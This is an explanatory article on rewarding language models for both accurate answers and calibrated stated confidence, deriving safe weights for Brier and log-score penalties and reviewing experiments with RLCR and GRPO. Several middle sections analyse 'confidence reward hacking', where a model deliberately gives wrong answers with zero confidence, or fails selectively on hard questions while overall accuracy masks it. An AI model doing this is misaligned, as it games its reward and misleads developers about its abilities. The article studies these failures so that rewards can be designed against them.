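# Rewarding AI Systems for Both Calibration and Task Performance

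## Why models are rewarded for accuracy and calibration together

A language model trained for both accuracy and calibration earns reward for giving the right answer and for accurately stating how likely that answer is to be right. The stated likelihood matters because people act on it. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. This handover fails if the network is just as confident when it is wrong. *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, from MIT EECS, says that a model that reports 95% certainty but is right half the time is more dangerous than one that simply gets answers wrong, because its users have no cue to get a second opinion.

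### Learning from checkable answers

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a program assigns it a number (the reward), and training makes outputs with high rewards more likely. For mathematics, code and short factual questions, the program can be simple because it only has to check the answer, giving 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Papers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A plainer name is correctness-only training.

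Many of the experiments on confidence use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), an algorithm introduced by *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The model writes a group of answers to each question, 64 in that paper. The algorithm calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are. The advantage sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it. If two of eight answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right answer then gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) summarizes the method as making the model more like the answers marked correct and less like the others.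 If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question doesn't push the model towards or away from any of them.

Confidence plays no part in any of this unless the reward includes it.

### Confidence and how to score it

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to get a confidence estimate from a language model. A developer can compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, sample many answers and count how often they agree, or have the model write down a number. The written number is the stated confidence, q, which runs from 0 to 1. Users can read it directly.

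A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches its success rate. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) gives the example of ten predictions made at confidence 0.7. The model is calibrated at that level if seven are right, but not if only four are. To be fully calibrated, its confidence must match its success rate at every level.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the mismatch between confidence and accuracy as a single number. Guo and colleagues sort answers into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 60 answers at confidence 0.9 and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 answers at 0.6 and gets 22 right (55%). The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

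AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which ECE does not. It is the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. For example, two right answers with confidence 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong answers with 0.7 and 0.3 make four right-wrong pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in three of them, so the AUROC is 0.75. Assigning confidence at random would give 0.5 on average.

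ECE and AUROC are computed over a set of answers, but a reward has to apply to a single answer. One option is to penalize the squared distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong. This is the Brier score, and it is a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster states the true probability. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.9 and 0.30 for stating 1.0. Without squaring, the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42 for stating 0.7 but only 0.30 for stating 1.0, so the model would be penalized less for falsely claiming certainty.

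The log score is another proper scoring rule. At confidence q, its penalty is −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. The penalty for a wrong answer is 2.3 at confidence 0.9, 4.6 at 0.99 and 6.9 at 0.999, and it has no upper limit, whereas the Brier penalty never exceeds 1. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) describes both scores as strictly proper, which means that only reporting the true probability gives the best expected score.

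### Why calibration alone is not a goal

A useless model can be perfectly calibrated. If it answers every question wrongly and states 0% confidence each time, its ECE and Brier score are both zero, the best possible values. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) mentions a less extreme case, in which a classifier can reach an ECE of about zero on a balanced test set by picking classes at random. With ten classes, it is right 10% of the time, so it only has to report 10% confidence.

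Training a model only for calibration can push it towards deliberately wrong answers. Suppose the reward is just the Brier penalty. If a model's answer is right with probability p and it honestly reports that probability, its average penalty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0. So when the model's best answer has an even chance of being right, it gets a higher reward for giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. The penalty also falls as p rises above 0.5, so the reward favours certainty, whether the answer is right or wrong. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, use the term confidence reward hacking for deliberately answering wrongly or declining to answer, with low stated confidence, to get a higher reward. They list the pure Brier score and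 the pure log score among the rewards that can be hacked this way. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, raise the same concern about earlier work that trained on a proper scoring rule alone, and they expect the problem to be worst in larger models.

A model that is always wrong can be identified by its accuracy. The problem is harder to spot in a model that is right 62% of the time and states 62% confidence on every question. Its ECE is zero and its accuracy may be as good as any rival's, but its confidence scores don't help a user decide which 38% of the answers to discard.

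The Brier score does register the problem, and a little algebra shows where. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) derives the result step by step. Group the answers by stated confidence. For group k, let wₖ be its share of all answers, qₖ its stated confidence and aₖ its success rate, and let ā be the overall accuracy. The average penalty within the group is aₖ(1 − qₖ)² + (1 − aₖ)qₖ², which rearranges to (qₖ − aₖ)² + aₖ(1 − aₖ). Over all groups,

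Brier = Σ wₖ(qₖ − aₖ)² + Σ wₖaₖ(1 − aₖ).

The sum of squared gaps is the miscalibration. *Deep Probability Estimation* (2021) calls the remaining sum refinement; it is small when success rates within the groups lie near 0 or 1. Refinement in turn equals ā(1 − ā) − Σ wₖ(aₖ − ā)², which gives

Brier = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

Discrimination is the variance of the success rates across groups, which measures how well the confidence separates better answers from worse ones. Uncertainty, ā(1 − ā), depends only on overall accuracy. For the model that always states 62%, miscalibration and discrimination are both zero, so the Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.62 × 0.38 ≈ 0.236.

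Another model with the same accuracy states 90% confidence on half of its answers and 34% on the other half, and its answers are right at those rates. Its discrimination is 0.28² ≈ 0.078, which lowers its Brier score to 0.157.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wrong, states 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Always states 62% | 62% | 0 | 0.236 | 0.5 |
| States 90% or 34%, correctly | 62% | 0 | 0.157 | 0.80 |
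| Always states 100% | 62% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.5 |

A developer can fix the ECE in the last row after training by replacing every 100% with 62%. Guo and colleagues found that a similar fix, adjusting the outputs by a single fitted number, worked surprisingly well for real classifiers on most of their datasets. But an adjustment that keeps the confidences in the same order doesn't change AUROC. Information about which answers are wrong has to come from either the model that wrote them or a second model trained to grade them.

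### Why correctness-only training produces overconfidence

A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one doesn't penalize wrong guesses. An answer with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Damani and colleagues add that a lucky guess earns as much as a careful solution, and they conclude that the reward encourages overconfident guessing.

This explains guessing convincingly, but it doesn't fully explain high stated confidence. The stated confidence q does not appear in the reward, so the model gets the same reward whether it states 10% or 100%. Tan and colleagues classify correctness-only reward as meeting the conditions for an honest incentive only weakly, because reporting the true probability scores no better than reporting any other number. Something besides the reward must therefore push confidence up. Ma and colleagues suggest that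 training to maximize the chance of a right answer can end with nearly all of the model's probability on a single response, and that the model then concentrates its probability in the same way on new questions where the response is wrong. They present this collapse onto one response as a property of any optimal solution, but the proof in their appendix supports only the weaker claim that the reward permits it, since spreading the probability over several right responses scores just as well.

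Ma and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Positive calibration error, which is expected calibration error counted only over the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

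Those last two figures match those Ma and colleagues report elsewhere for confidence computed from word probabilities, so the rise probably concerns those probabilities rather than the number the model would write down. Their results for stated confidence differ. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, training raised accuracy from 46.4% to 57.4%, lowered ECE from 0.435 to 0.372, and also lowered positive calibration error. This is less of an improvement than it seems, because a model that always states 95% would cut its ECE from 0.49 to 0.38 if its accuracy rose from 46% to 57%. Training also lowered AUROC from 0.609 to 0.532, so the stated numbers then barely separated right answers from wrong ones.

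Damani and colleagues found a starker version of the same result. They trained Qwen2.5-7B only for correctness on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. The trained model had never practised stating a confidence, so they appended a request for a number from 0 to 100. The Brier score was 0.37, the ECE 0.37 and the AUROC 0.50, consistent with a model that states roughly 100% every time and is right 63% of the time. If it had stated 63% every time, the same answers would have had a Brier score of 0.233 and an ECE of zero.

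But the untrained model's ECE on HotpotQA was even higher, at 0.53, because it was wrong more often. Six datasets on which the model had not trained give clearer evidence that the training harms calibration. Accuracy on them barely changed, from 53.3% to 53.9%, while ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes large reasoning models as often still overconfident in their wrong answers, despite their gains in accuracy.

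### What happens to the task

The obvious remedy is to make the reward depend on the model's confidence as well. Damani and colleagues do this in RLCR, which subtracts the Brier score from the correctness reward. This raises the question of whether the model still gets as many answers right as it would if trained for correctness alone.

Rewarding a model for calibration can reduce its accuracy, and in the extreme case the model deliberately gives wrong answers. Improving accuracy can also make a model's probabilities worse, and this happened before anyone trained language models with such rewards. Guo and colleagues found that late in an image classifier's training, its test error fell from 29% to 27% while its log score on the test images got worse.

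Rewarding calibration does not guarantee informative confidence either. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that the stated confidences of models trained with RLCR and similar methods still cluster around a few values, and that right and wrong answers share these values. This is similar to the problem with the model that always states 62%, whose confidence cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

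Training can produce a poorly calibrated model even when the reward contains only a calibration term. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disturbing a given gene would strongly affect a cell, with the log score as the whole reward. Standard GRPO, which divides advantages by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, produced an ECE of 0.29. Without that division, ECE was 0.04. All predictions in a group are scored against the same outcome, so once they cluster above one half, their rewards vary more when the event doesn't happen than when it does. Dividing by the larger standard deviation shrinks the penalties that would limit overconfidence, and this effect grows as the model becomes more overconfident.

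*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training models to forecast events, shows that the same division can also flatten probabilities or shift them between outcomes, so it does not always cause overconfidence. Damani and colleagues left the division out when they trained with RLCR. In the gene experiment, accuracy was 67% with the division and 68% without it, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the fault.

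## How much weight calibration can carry before wrong answers pay

RLCR subtracts the whole Brier score from the correctness reward, but a developer could just as well subtract half of it, or twice as much. Let c be the outcome of an answer, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let k be the calibration weight, the number that multiplies the Brier score. The joint reward is then

reward = c − k(q − c)².

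With weight k on calibration and stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −kq². Correctness-only training is k = 0, and RLCR is k = 1. When the Brier score is the whole reward, a deliberately wrong answer can earn more than the model's best attempt. Damani and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen at k = 1. At any higher k, it happens again on questions that are hard enough.

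### Where the limit comes from

Suppose an answer is right with probability p and the model states confidence q. The expected reward is p(1 − k(1 − q)²) − (1 − p)kq², which rearranges to

p − kp(1 − p) − k(q − p)².

The stated confidence appears only in the last term, which is zero when q = p and negative otherwise. So the model does best by reporting its true chance of success at any weight above zero. The weight determines how much misreporting lowers the expected reward. Stating 90% for an answer that is right 60% of the time lowers it by 0.09 at k = 1 but only 0.009 at k = 0.1. With a very small weight, honesty is still optimal, but the model gains little by learning it.

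An honest model's expected reward is p − kp(1 − p). This must rise with p for training to push the model towards better answers. Its slope, 1 − k + 2kp, is smallest at p = 0, where it equals 1 − k. Any k up to 1 is therefore a safe weight, meaning that an honest model never gets a higher expected reward from an answer that is less likely to be right. At k = 1 the expected reward is p². The table gives an honest model's expected reward at five weights.

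| Chance of being right | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.055 | 0.01 | −0.035 | −0.08 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.195 | 0.09 | −0.015 | −0.12 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.595 | 0.49 | 0.385 | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.855 | 0.81 | 0.765 | 0.72 |

A model can always get a reward of zero by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. If k is above 1, this beats an honest attempt whenever p is below 1 − 1/k, which is one third at k = 1.5 and one half at k = 2.

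The expected reward starts rising at p = (k − 1)/2k, before the break-even point at p = 1 − 1/k. At k = 2, it falls to −0.125 at p = 0.25, then climbs back to zero at p = 0.5. Tan and colleagues describe the reward at k = 2 as non-hackable for success probabilities above 0.25, which is true if the model only compares answers within that range. But a model with a 40% chance of success expects −0.08 from trying and zero from failing on purpose, so the relevant threshold is 1 − 1/k.

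Tan and colleagues describe a strategy in which the model gives its best answer on some attempts and gibberish on the rest, and states the resulting lower probability. Under the Brier reward, this never beats the better of always trying and always failing on a given question, because the curve p − kp(1 − p) bends upwards. At k = 1.5, a model that hacks the reward would therefore deliberately fail the questions it has less than a one-in-three chance of getting right, and try on the rest. Tan and colleagues warn that a developer may miss this selective failure if overall accuracy rises during training.

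The joint reward can also be written as

(1 − k)c + k[c − (q − c)²].

The second part is the RLCR reward. For k between 0 and 1, the joint reward is a weighted average of the correctness-only reward and the RLCR reward. When k is above 1, the first part turns negative, and the joint reward is k times the RLCR reward minus a penalty of k − 1 for every right answer.

The limit of 1 assumes that, before the Brier penalty, a right answer earns exactly 1 more than a wrong one. Rewards on other scales have to be converted first. This is possible because multiplying the whole reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change which behavior earns the most, as Tan and colleagues show for joint rewards in general. If right answers earn +1 and wrong ones −1, the limit on the Brier score's weight is 2. A reward made of 30% correctness and 70% Brier score converts to a weight of k = 0.7/0.3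 ≈ 2.33, which is above the limit of 1. Under that reward, a model earns more on average by failing on purpose whenever its chance of answering correctly is below 57%.

### What a safe weight still changes

At stated confidence q, a right answer earns 1 − k + 2kq more than a wrong one. This is the slope from the previous derivation with q in place of p. The two match because raising the chance of success by one percentage point turns one answer in a hundred from wrong to right, and each such change adds the difference between the two rewards.

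Under correctness-only training, the reward gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 on every question. At k = 1 the gap is 2q, so a right answer earns 0.2 more than a wrong one at 10% confidence and 1.8 more at 90%. At k = 0.5 the gaps are 0.6 and 1.4. Moving from certain failure to certain success adds exactly 1 at every weight, so a higher weight shifts the incentive from hard questions to easy ones without weakening it overall. At k = 1, a calibrated model gains 0.03 by improving from 10% to 20% accuracy on a question, and 0.17 by improving from 80% to 90%. Under correctness-only training, either improvement would add 0.10.

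The same shift occurs in GRPO. Suppose one of eight answers to a hard question is right and the model states 12.5% confidence on all of them. If the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the right answer gets an advantage of 0.875 under correctness-only training and about 0.22 at k = 1. With the division, the advantage is about 2.65 in both cases, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. But the same division made Bereket and Leskovec's gene-prediction model overconfident, so restoring it to help with hard questions risks overconfidence.

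The reward gap between right and wrong answers depends on the confidence the model states, whether or not that confidence is accurate. If a model starts out overconfident and states 90% on a question it usually gets wrong, the gap is 1.8, which is larger than under correctness-only training. The gap shrinks as the model learns to state low confidence on hard questions, so the incentive to improve on them weakens as calibration training starts to work.

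*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), a paper on agents that use tools, raises a related concern about k = 1. At that weight, the lowest reward for a right answer, which the model gets by stating 0% confidence, and the highest reward for a wrong answer are both zero. The paper suggests that this may make learning sensitive to the training data, and it tries two remedies. The first lowers the weight to 1/3, so right answers earn between 2/3 and 1 and wrong ones earn between −1/3 and 0. The second is a margin-separated reward, which gives right answers at least 1 at any stated confidence and wrong ones at most 0.

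At k = 1, failing on purpose never has the higher expected reward, because it earns zero and any honest attempt with p above zero earns p². *The Confidence Dichotomy* presents the margin-separated reward as closing a "safe failure" loophole, but its actual effect is to give the model a stronger incentive to start improving on questions it always fails. At k = 1 the slope of the expected reward at p = 0 is zero, so going from 0% to 1% adds only 0.0001, compared with about 0.0067 at k = 1/3.

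### The log score has no safe weight

If the log score replaces the Brier score, a right answer stated with confidence q earns 1 + k ln q and a wrong one earns k ln(1 − q). The gap between them is 1 + k ln(q/(1 − q)). The logarithm falls without limit as q approaches zero, so for any positive k, a wrong answer earns more than a right one when q is low enough. At k = 1 and 1% confidence, a right answer earns about −3.6 and a wrong one about −0.01.

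If a model honestly reports its chance p of answering correctly, its expected reward is p + k[p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)]. At k = 1, this reaches a minimum of −0.31 at p ≈ 0.27 and stays negative until p ≈ 0.648, the break-even point that Tan and colleagues give. A model trained on this reward would therefore earn more by deliberately failing every question where its chance is below about 65%. The Brier weight would have to be about 2.8 to produce the same break-even point.

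| Weight on the log score | Expected reward falls as p rises, up to | Sure failure pays more than trying, up to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 31% |
| 0.25 | 1.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.188 (= 1/ln 202) | 0.49% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 0.012% |

The problem becomes negligible fairly quickly. Tan and colleagues consider hacking unlikely in practice once the weight is below about 0.1.

A developer can also remove it by clipping, which keeps the stated confidence from going below a floor. This works if a right answer at the floor earns at least as much as a wrong answer there. For a floor a, that requires k ≤ 1/ln((1 − a)/a). With a floor of 1/203, about half a percent, the highest safe weight is 1/ln 202. Tan and colleagues use this weight in one of their reward schemes. Their models state whole numbers n from 0 to 100, which the training program converts to (n + 0.5)/101, so the lowest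 possible confidence is 1/202, just above the floor. A right answer at the lowest confidence then earns 0 and a wrong answer at the highest earns −1, the same extremes as under RLCR.

The floor on stated confidence limits the calibration weight k. A floor of 5% allows k up to 0.34. At k = 1 the floor would have to be 27%, so the model could not tell users that an answer has a lower chance of being right. Restricting reports to whole numbers does little harm by itself. Tan and colleagues prove that the best report is then one of the two allowed values on either side of the true probability, so the error is at most one step.

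### A test for any joint reward

Damani and colleagues prove their result for a whole family of rewards, λc − S(q, c), where S is a scoring rule and λ is the payment for a right answer. Their first lemma states that honest confidence is optimal exactly when S is proper. Their second states that, among honest reports, a better answer never earns less exactly when

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

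The left side is the extra penalty that the scoring rule puts on a right answer compared with a wrong one at the same confidence. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2p, which has a maximum of 1 at p = 0, so λ must be at least 1. This is equivalent to the limit k ≤ 1. For the log score it is ln((1 − p)/p), which has no upper limit, so no finite λ is enough.

The proof depends on one observation. When p rises slightly, an honest model's expected reward changes for two reasons: the answer is right more often, and the model states a slightly higher number. The second change has no effect to first order, because under a proper scoring rule the honest number is already the best one, and a small step away from the top of a smooth curve costs almost nothing. Only the first change remains, and it gives a slope of λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. (The last line of the published proof drops λ and reverses a sign,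 but the condition stated in the lemma is correct.)

Theorem 1, the paper's main result, applies both lemmas to RLCR. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the answer's true probability of being right. Among answers with confidence stated this way, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

Tan and colleagues start from a different place. They let the reward for a right answer, f(q), and the reward for a wrong one, g(q), be any smooth functions of stated confidence. They prove that a pair gives the right incentives, at least weakly, if and only if it meets these conditions:

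1. f′(q)/(q − 1) and g′(q)/q are the same function, h(q).
2. h(q) is never positive.
3. At the lowest confidence, f is at least as large as g.

If a model is right with probability q and honestly states q, the first condition makes its expected gain on right answers from stating slightly more confidence equal its expected loss on wrong ones. Adding the second condition makes f rise with confidence and g fall, so honesty maximizes expected reward. The third then guarantees that a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at every confidence, because the gap between f and g only grows as confidence rises. If h is negative everywhere, the incentives are strict. For the Brier reward, h = −2k, so the first two conditions hold at any positive weight, and only the third fails above k = 1. For correctness-only training, h = 0, so the incentives are only weak.

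Tan and colleagues describe their result as more general because the bonus for a right answer can vary with confidence, but the difference seems smaller than that. For any f and g that make honesty optimal, setting S(q, 1) = λ − f(q) and S(q, 0) = −g(q) gives a proper scoring rule of the kind that Damani and colleagues cover, and their inequality becomes f(p) ≥ g(p). Tan and colleagues do advance the work in a useful way, because a developer now has to check this inequality only at the lowest confidence and has a recipe for building new rewards.

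The construction starts from a quiz in which a right answer scores 1, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t). Answering has a positive expected score only if the chance of being right is above the threshold t. A model that states confidence q is then scored on many such quizzes with different thresholds, answering those with thresholds below q and declining the rest. A weighted average of these scores gives a pair f and g that passes the test. Tan and colleagues prove that every safe reward is an average of this kind plus two constants, one added to f and one to g, with the constant for right answers at least as large as the one for wrong answers. RLCR puts a weight of 2(1 − t) on threshold t, so low thresholds count more.

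Weighting all thresholds equally gives f(q) = q and g(q) = q + ln(1 − q), which Tan and colleagues call the Brier-log hybrid. Its penalty for confident errors is unbounded, with a wrong answer earning −1.4 at 90% confidence and −3.6 at 99%. The hybrid is still safe, because a right answer always earns more than a wrong one at the same confidence. Damani and colleagues state in their main text that the scoring rule should be bounded, but their second lemma requires less. The ordinary log score fails because it heavily penalizes right answers given at low confidence, not because it is harsh on confident errors.

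### Rewards that lean one way

Two safe rewards can have the same optimum but penalize mistakes around it differently. Under RLCR, a model that misses the true probability by 0.2 loses 0.04 in expected reward whether it states too much or too little. Tan and colleagues construct asymmetric rewards and arrange them from overconfident to underconfident. The Overconfidence-m and Underconfidence-m families (m replaces their k to avoid a clash with the calibration weight) both become RLCR as m approaches zero. As m grows, Overconfidence-m approaches correctness-only training and Underconfidence-m approaches the Brier-log hybrid. The table gives the loss in expected reward when an answer has an even chance of being right.

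| Reward | Loss from stating 30% | Loss from stating 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.009 | 0.005 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.038 | 0.055 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.032 | 0.055 |

Correctness-only training does not itself favor overconfidence or underconfidence. It is placed at the overconfident end only because the neighboring family of rewards approaches it in the limit. Overconfidence-1000 is already close to that limit, and its penalties for overconfidence and underconfidence are both so small that its lean toward overconfidence may matter less than the weakness of the calibration signal.

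The reward's asymmetry matters only when the model's report is away from the optimum. Tan and colleagues' claim that a model unsure of its true probability has an incentive to err in the direction with the smaller penalty isn't quite right for a model that can average over its uncertainty. Expected reward is linear in the probability p of being correct, so if the model thinks p is equally likely to be 40% or 60%, its best report is 50% under every reward that makes honesty strictly optimal. The asymmetry does matter when the reported number is noisy, or when training stops before the model has learned to report well. Both are realistic, and in Tan and colleagues' experiments the models' confidence mostly leaned in the expected direction. They suggest these rewards for cases where a model has limited capacity or the optimization is difficult.

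The hybrid also gives a weaker incentive than RLCR to get hard questions right. The difference in reward between a right and a wrong answer at confidence q is −ln(1 − q), which is about 0.105 at 10% confidence, roughly half of RLCR's 0.2. A developer who chooses the hybrid to discourage confident errors therefore also rewards progress less where the model is weakest.

### Several answers to one question

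Some questions have more than one right answer, and others leave too much open for a single answer to be enough. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) extends RLCR to a model that gives K different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score over the K answers. It reduces to the RLCR reward when the model gives one answer and only one answer is correct.

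One of their sample outputs lists three diagnoses for a patient: tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. If the first two counted as correct, the squared errors would be 0.36, 0.49 and 0.09, which average 0.31, and the reward would be 2 − 0.31 = 1.69.

The reward adds up the right answers but averages the Brier scores, so each answer carries a calibration weight of 1/K. With three answers the weight is 1/3, well inside the safe range, and a right answer earns 0.73 more than a wrong one at 10% confidence and 1.27 more at 90%. The earlier derivation applies to each answer separately, so an honest model earns the most by listing the K answers most likely to be right. This holds only if the answers must be distinct, since otherwise the model could list its most likely answer three times. Puri and colleagues add a format reward to enforce this. When only one answer can be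 correct, the format reward also requires the confidences to add up to no more than 1, which honest probabilities do anyway.

### What the theorems assume

Both theorems describe the model that earns the most reward and assume that training can reach it. They treat p as a known property of each answer. Damani and colleagues point out in a footnote that a written answer is either right or wrong, and that the uncertainty belongs to a predictor with limited information or computation. Such a predictor may misjudge some of its own methods. Suppose one way of solving a problem works 60% of the time but the model always states 100% confidence in it, while another works 50% of the time and the model states 50%. At k = 1, the 60% method would earn 0.36 with accurate confidence but loses 0.16 to overconfidence, leaving 0.20. The 50% method earns 0.25, so training pushes the model towards it until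 the model learns to judge the 60% method accurately. At k = 0.25, the 60% method earns more, 0.50 compared with about 0.44.

The theorems also let the model choose the best answer to each question separately. A model of limited size may have to accept one general strategy for many questions. Averaged over a dataset, the reward at k = 1 equals

(accuracy)² + discrimination − miscalibration,

which follows from the breakdown of the Brier score in the previous section. Compare a model that is right 60% of the time on every question, and says so, with one that is always right on half the questions, always wrong on the other half, and knows which half is which. The first earns 0.36 and the second 0.50, although the second answers fewer questions correctly. The first earns more only if k is below about 0.42. Many users would prefer the second model, so this isn't obviously a fault, but it does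 mean that a safe weight is no guarantee against lower accuracy.

Another assumption is that every answer is either right or wrong and is graded correctly. Tan and colleagues list partial credit and grading errors as limitations of their work. With an imperfect grader, the model learns the probability that the grader will accept its answer. Damani and colleagues grade HotpotQA by exact string match, so a correct answer in different words counts as wrong, and a well-trained model should lower its confidence accordingly. Questions that lack the necessary information are harder to classify. Tan and colleagues leave open whether the model should say "not enough information" with full confidence or guess with confidence close to zero, and the grading rule determines which response earns more reward.

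Finally, every success has to earn the same reward. If a right answer to some question earns only 0.5, the highest safe weight for that question is also 0.5. If a developer sets k = 1 for the whole dataset, failing on purpose at that question gives a higher expected reward than trying whenever the chance of success is below one half.

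## Accuracy lost at weights that are safe in theory

A safe weight removes the incentive to fail on purpose, but a model can still lose accuracy in training. To measure the loss, researchers train the same model twice, once for correctness alone and once with a safe joint reward, and compare how many questions each version gets right. On question answering and moderately hard mathematics, the difference is usually about one percentage point or less. On competition mathematics and programming, one group found average losses of three to five points. Another found losses of as much as 20 points with a reward that had sound incentives.

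### Small differences on HotpotQA and Big-Math

Damani and colleagues trained three models on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. A third of the questions lacked one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer, and another third lacked both, so the models had to notice when evidence was missing. The 1,000 test questions had both paragraphs. For mathematics, they trained on 15,000 problems from the Big-Math collection and averaged accuracy over three test sets: other Big-Math problems, MATH-500 (competition problems) and GSM8K (school word problems).

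| Model | Training data | Accuracy, correctness-only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness-only | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| OLMo-2-7B | HotpotQA | 61.7% | 61.3% | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | HotpotQA | 62.7% | 61.8% | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Big-Math | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |

RLCR is less accurate in every row, but always by less than one point. The test is too small to distinguish a gap of this size from zero. Damani and colleagues report a 95% interval of about ±3 points for each accuracy in the first row. If the two results are treated as independent, the interval for the 0.9-point loss runs from roughly −3.4 to +5.2 points, where negative values mean RLCR is more accurate. Both models answered the same questions, so a question-by-question comparison would probably narrow the interval, but it would still leave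 out variation between training runs.

Tan and colleagues got similar results with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 65.7% after correctness-only training and 65.0% after RLCR. On Big-Math, RLCR was less than a point behind on easy and medium problems and 1.1 points behind on hard ones. Since RLCR scored lower in nearly all of these comparisons, a true loss of about half a point is plausible, though none of the experiments could measure a loss that small.

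### What the lost accuracy buys

On HotpotQA, RLCR lowered ECE from 0.37 to 0.03 and lost 0.9 points of accuracy. The gain appears smaller when measured by the Brier score, which fell from 0.37 to 0.21. The same answers with a constant forecast of 62.1% would score about 0.235, only about 0.025 worse than RLCR.

The two replications do worse by this standard. OLMo-2 trained with RLCR had a Brier score of 0.24, about the same as a constant forecast at its accuracy. Qwen3-8B had 0.28, compared with 0.236 for its constant forecast. Their confidence carried a little information about which answers were wrong, since both had an AUROC of 0.58, up from 0.51 and 0.53 under correctness-only training. The AUROC of Qwen2.5-7B rose much more, from 0.50 to 0.69.

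RLCR looks better when some questions lack the evidence needed to answer them. On a 500-question test set of this kind, built the same way as the training data, the RLCR version of Qwen2.5-7B had a Brier score of 0.19, compared with 0.247 for a constant forecast, and an AUROC of 0.80. The model can detect a missing paragraph, which gives it a basis for lowering its confidence on some questions and not others. Accuracy was 44.4%, against 46.0% for correctness-only training, a difference again well within the margin of error.

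Damani and colleagues also tried to get confidence scores from the correctness-only model without changing its reward. The average probability it gave to the words of its answer had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, slightly above RLCR's 0.69. Those probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 0.36, but a developer could rescale them afterwards. A second 7-billion-parameter model, trained to grade the first one's answers, came close to RLCR on HotpotQA and did better on mathematics (an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67). This approach takes more compute, because two large models have to run for every question. On familiar questions, then, RLCR's main advantage is that one model supplies both the answer and a usable confidence score.

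### Longer answers

The RLCR model writes an average of 249 tokens (words or pieces of words) per HotpotQA answer, compared with 92 for the correctness-only model. Most of the extra text is an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, which the prompt asks the model to write before stating its confidence. When Damani and colleagues told the trained RLCR model to skip the analysis, the average fell to 113 tokens and accuracy barely changed, at 61.7%.

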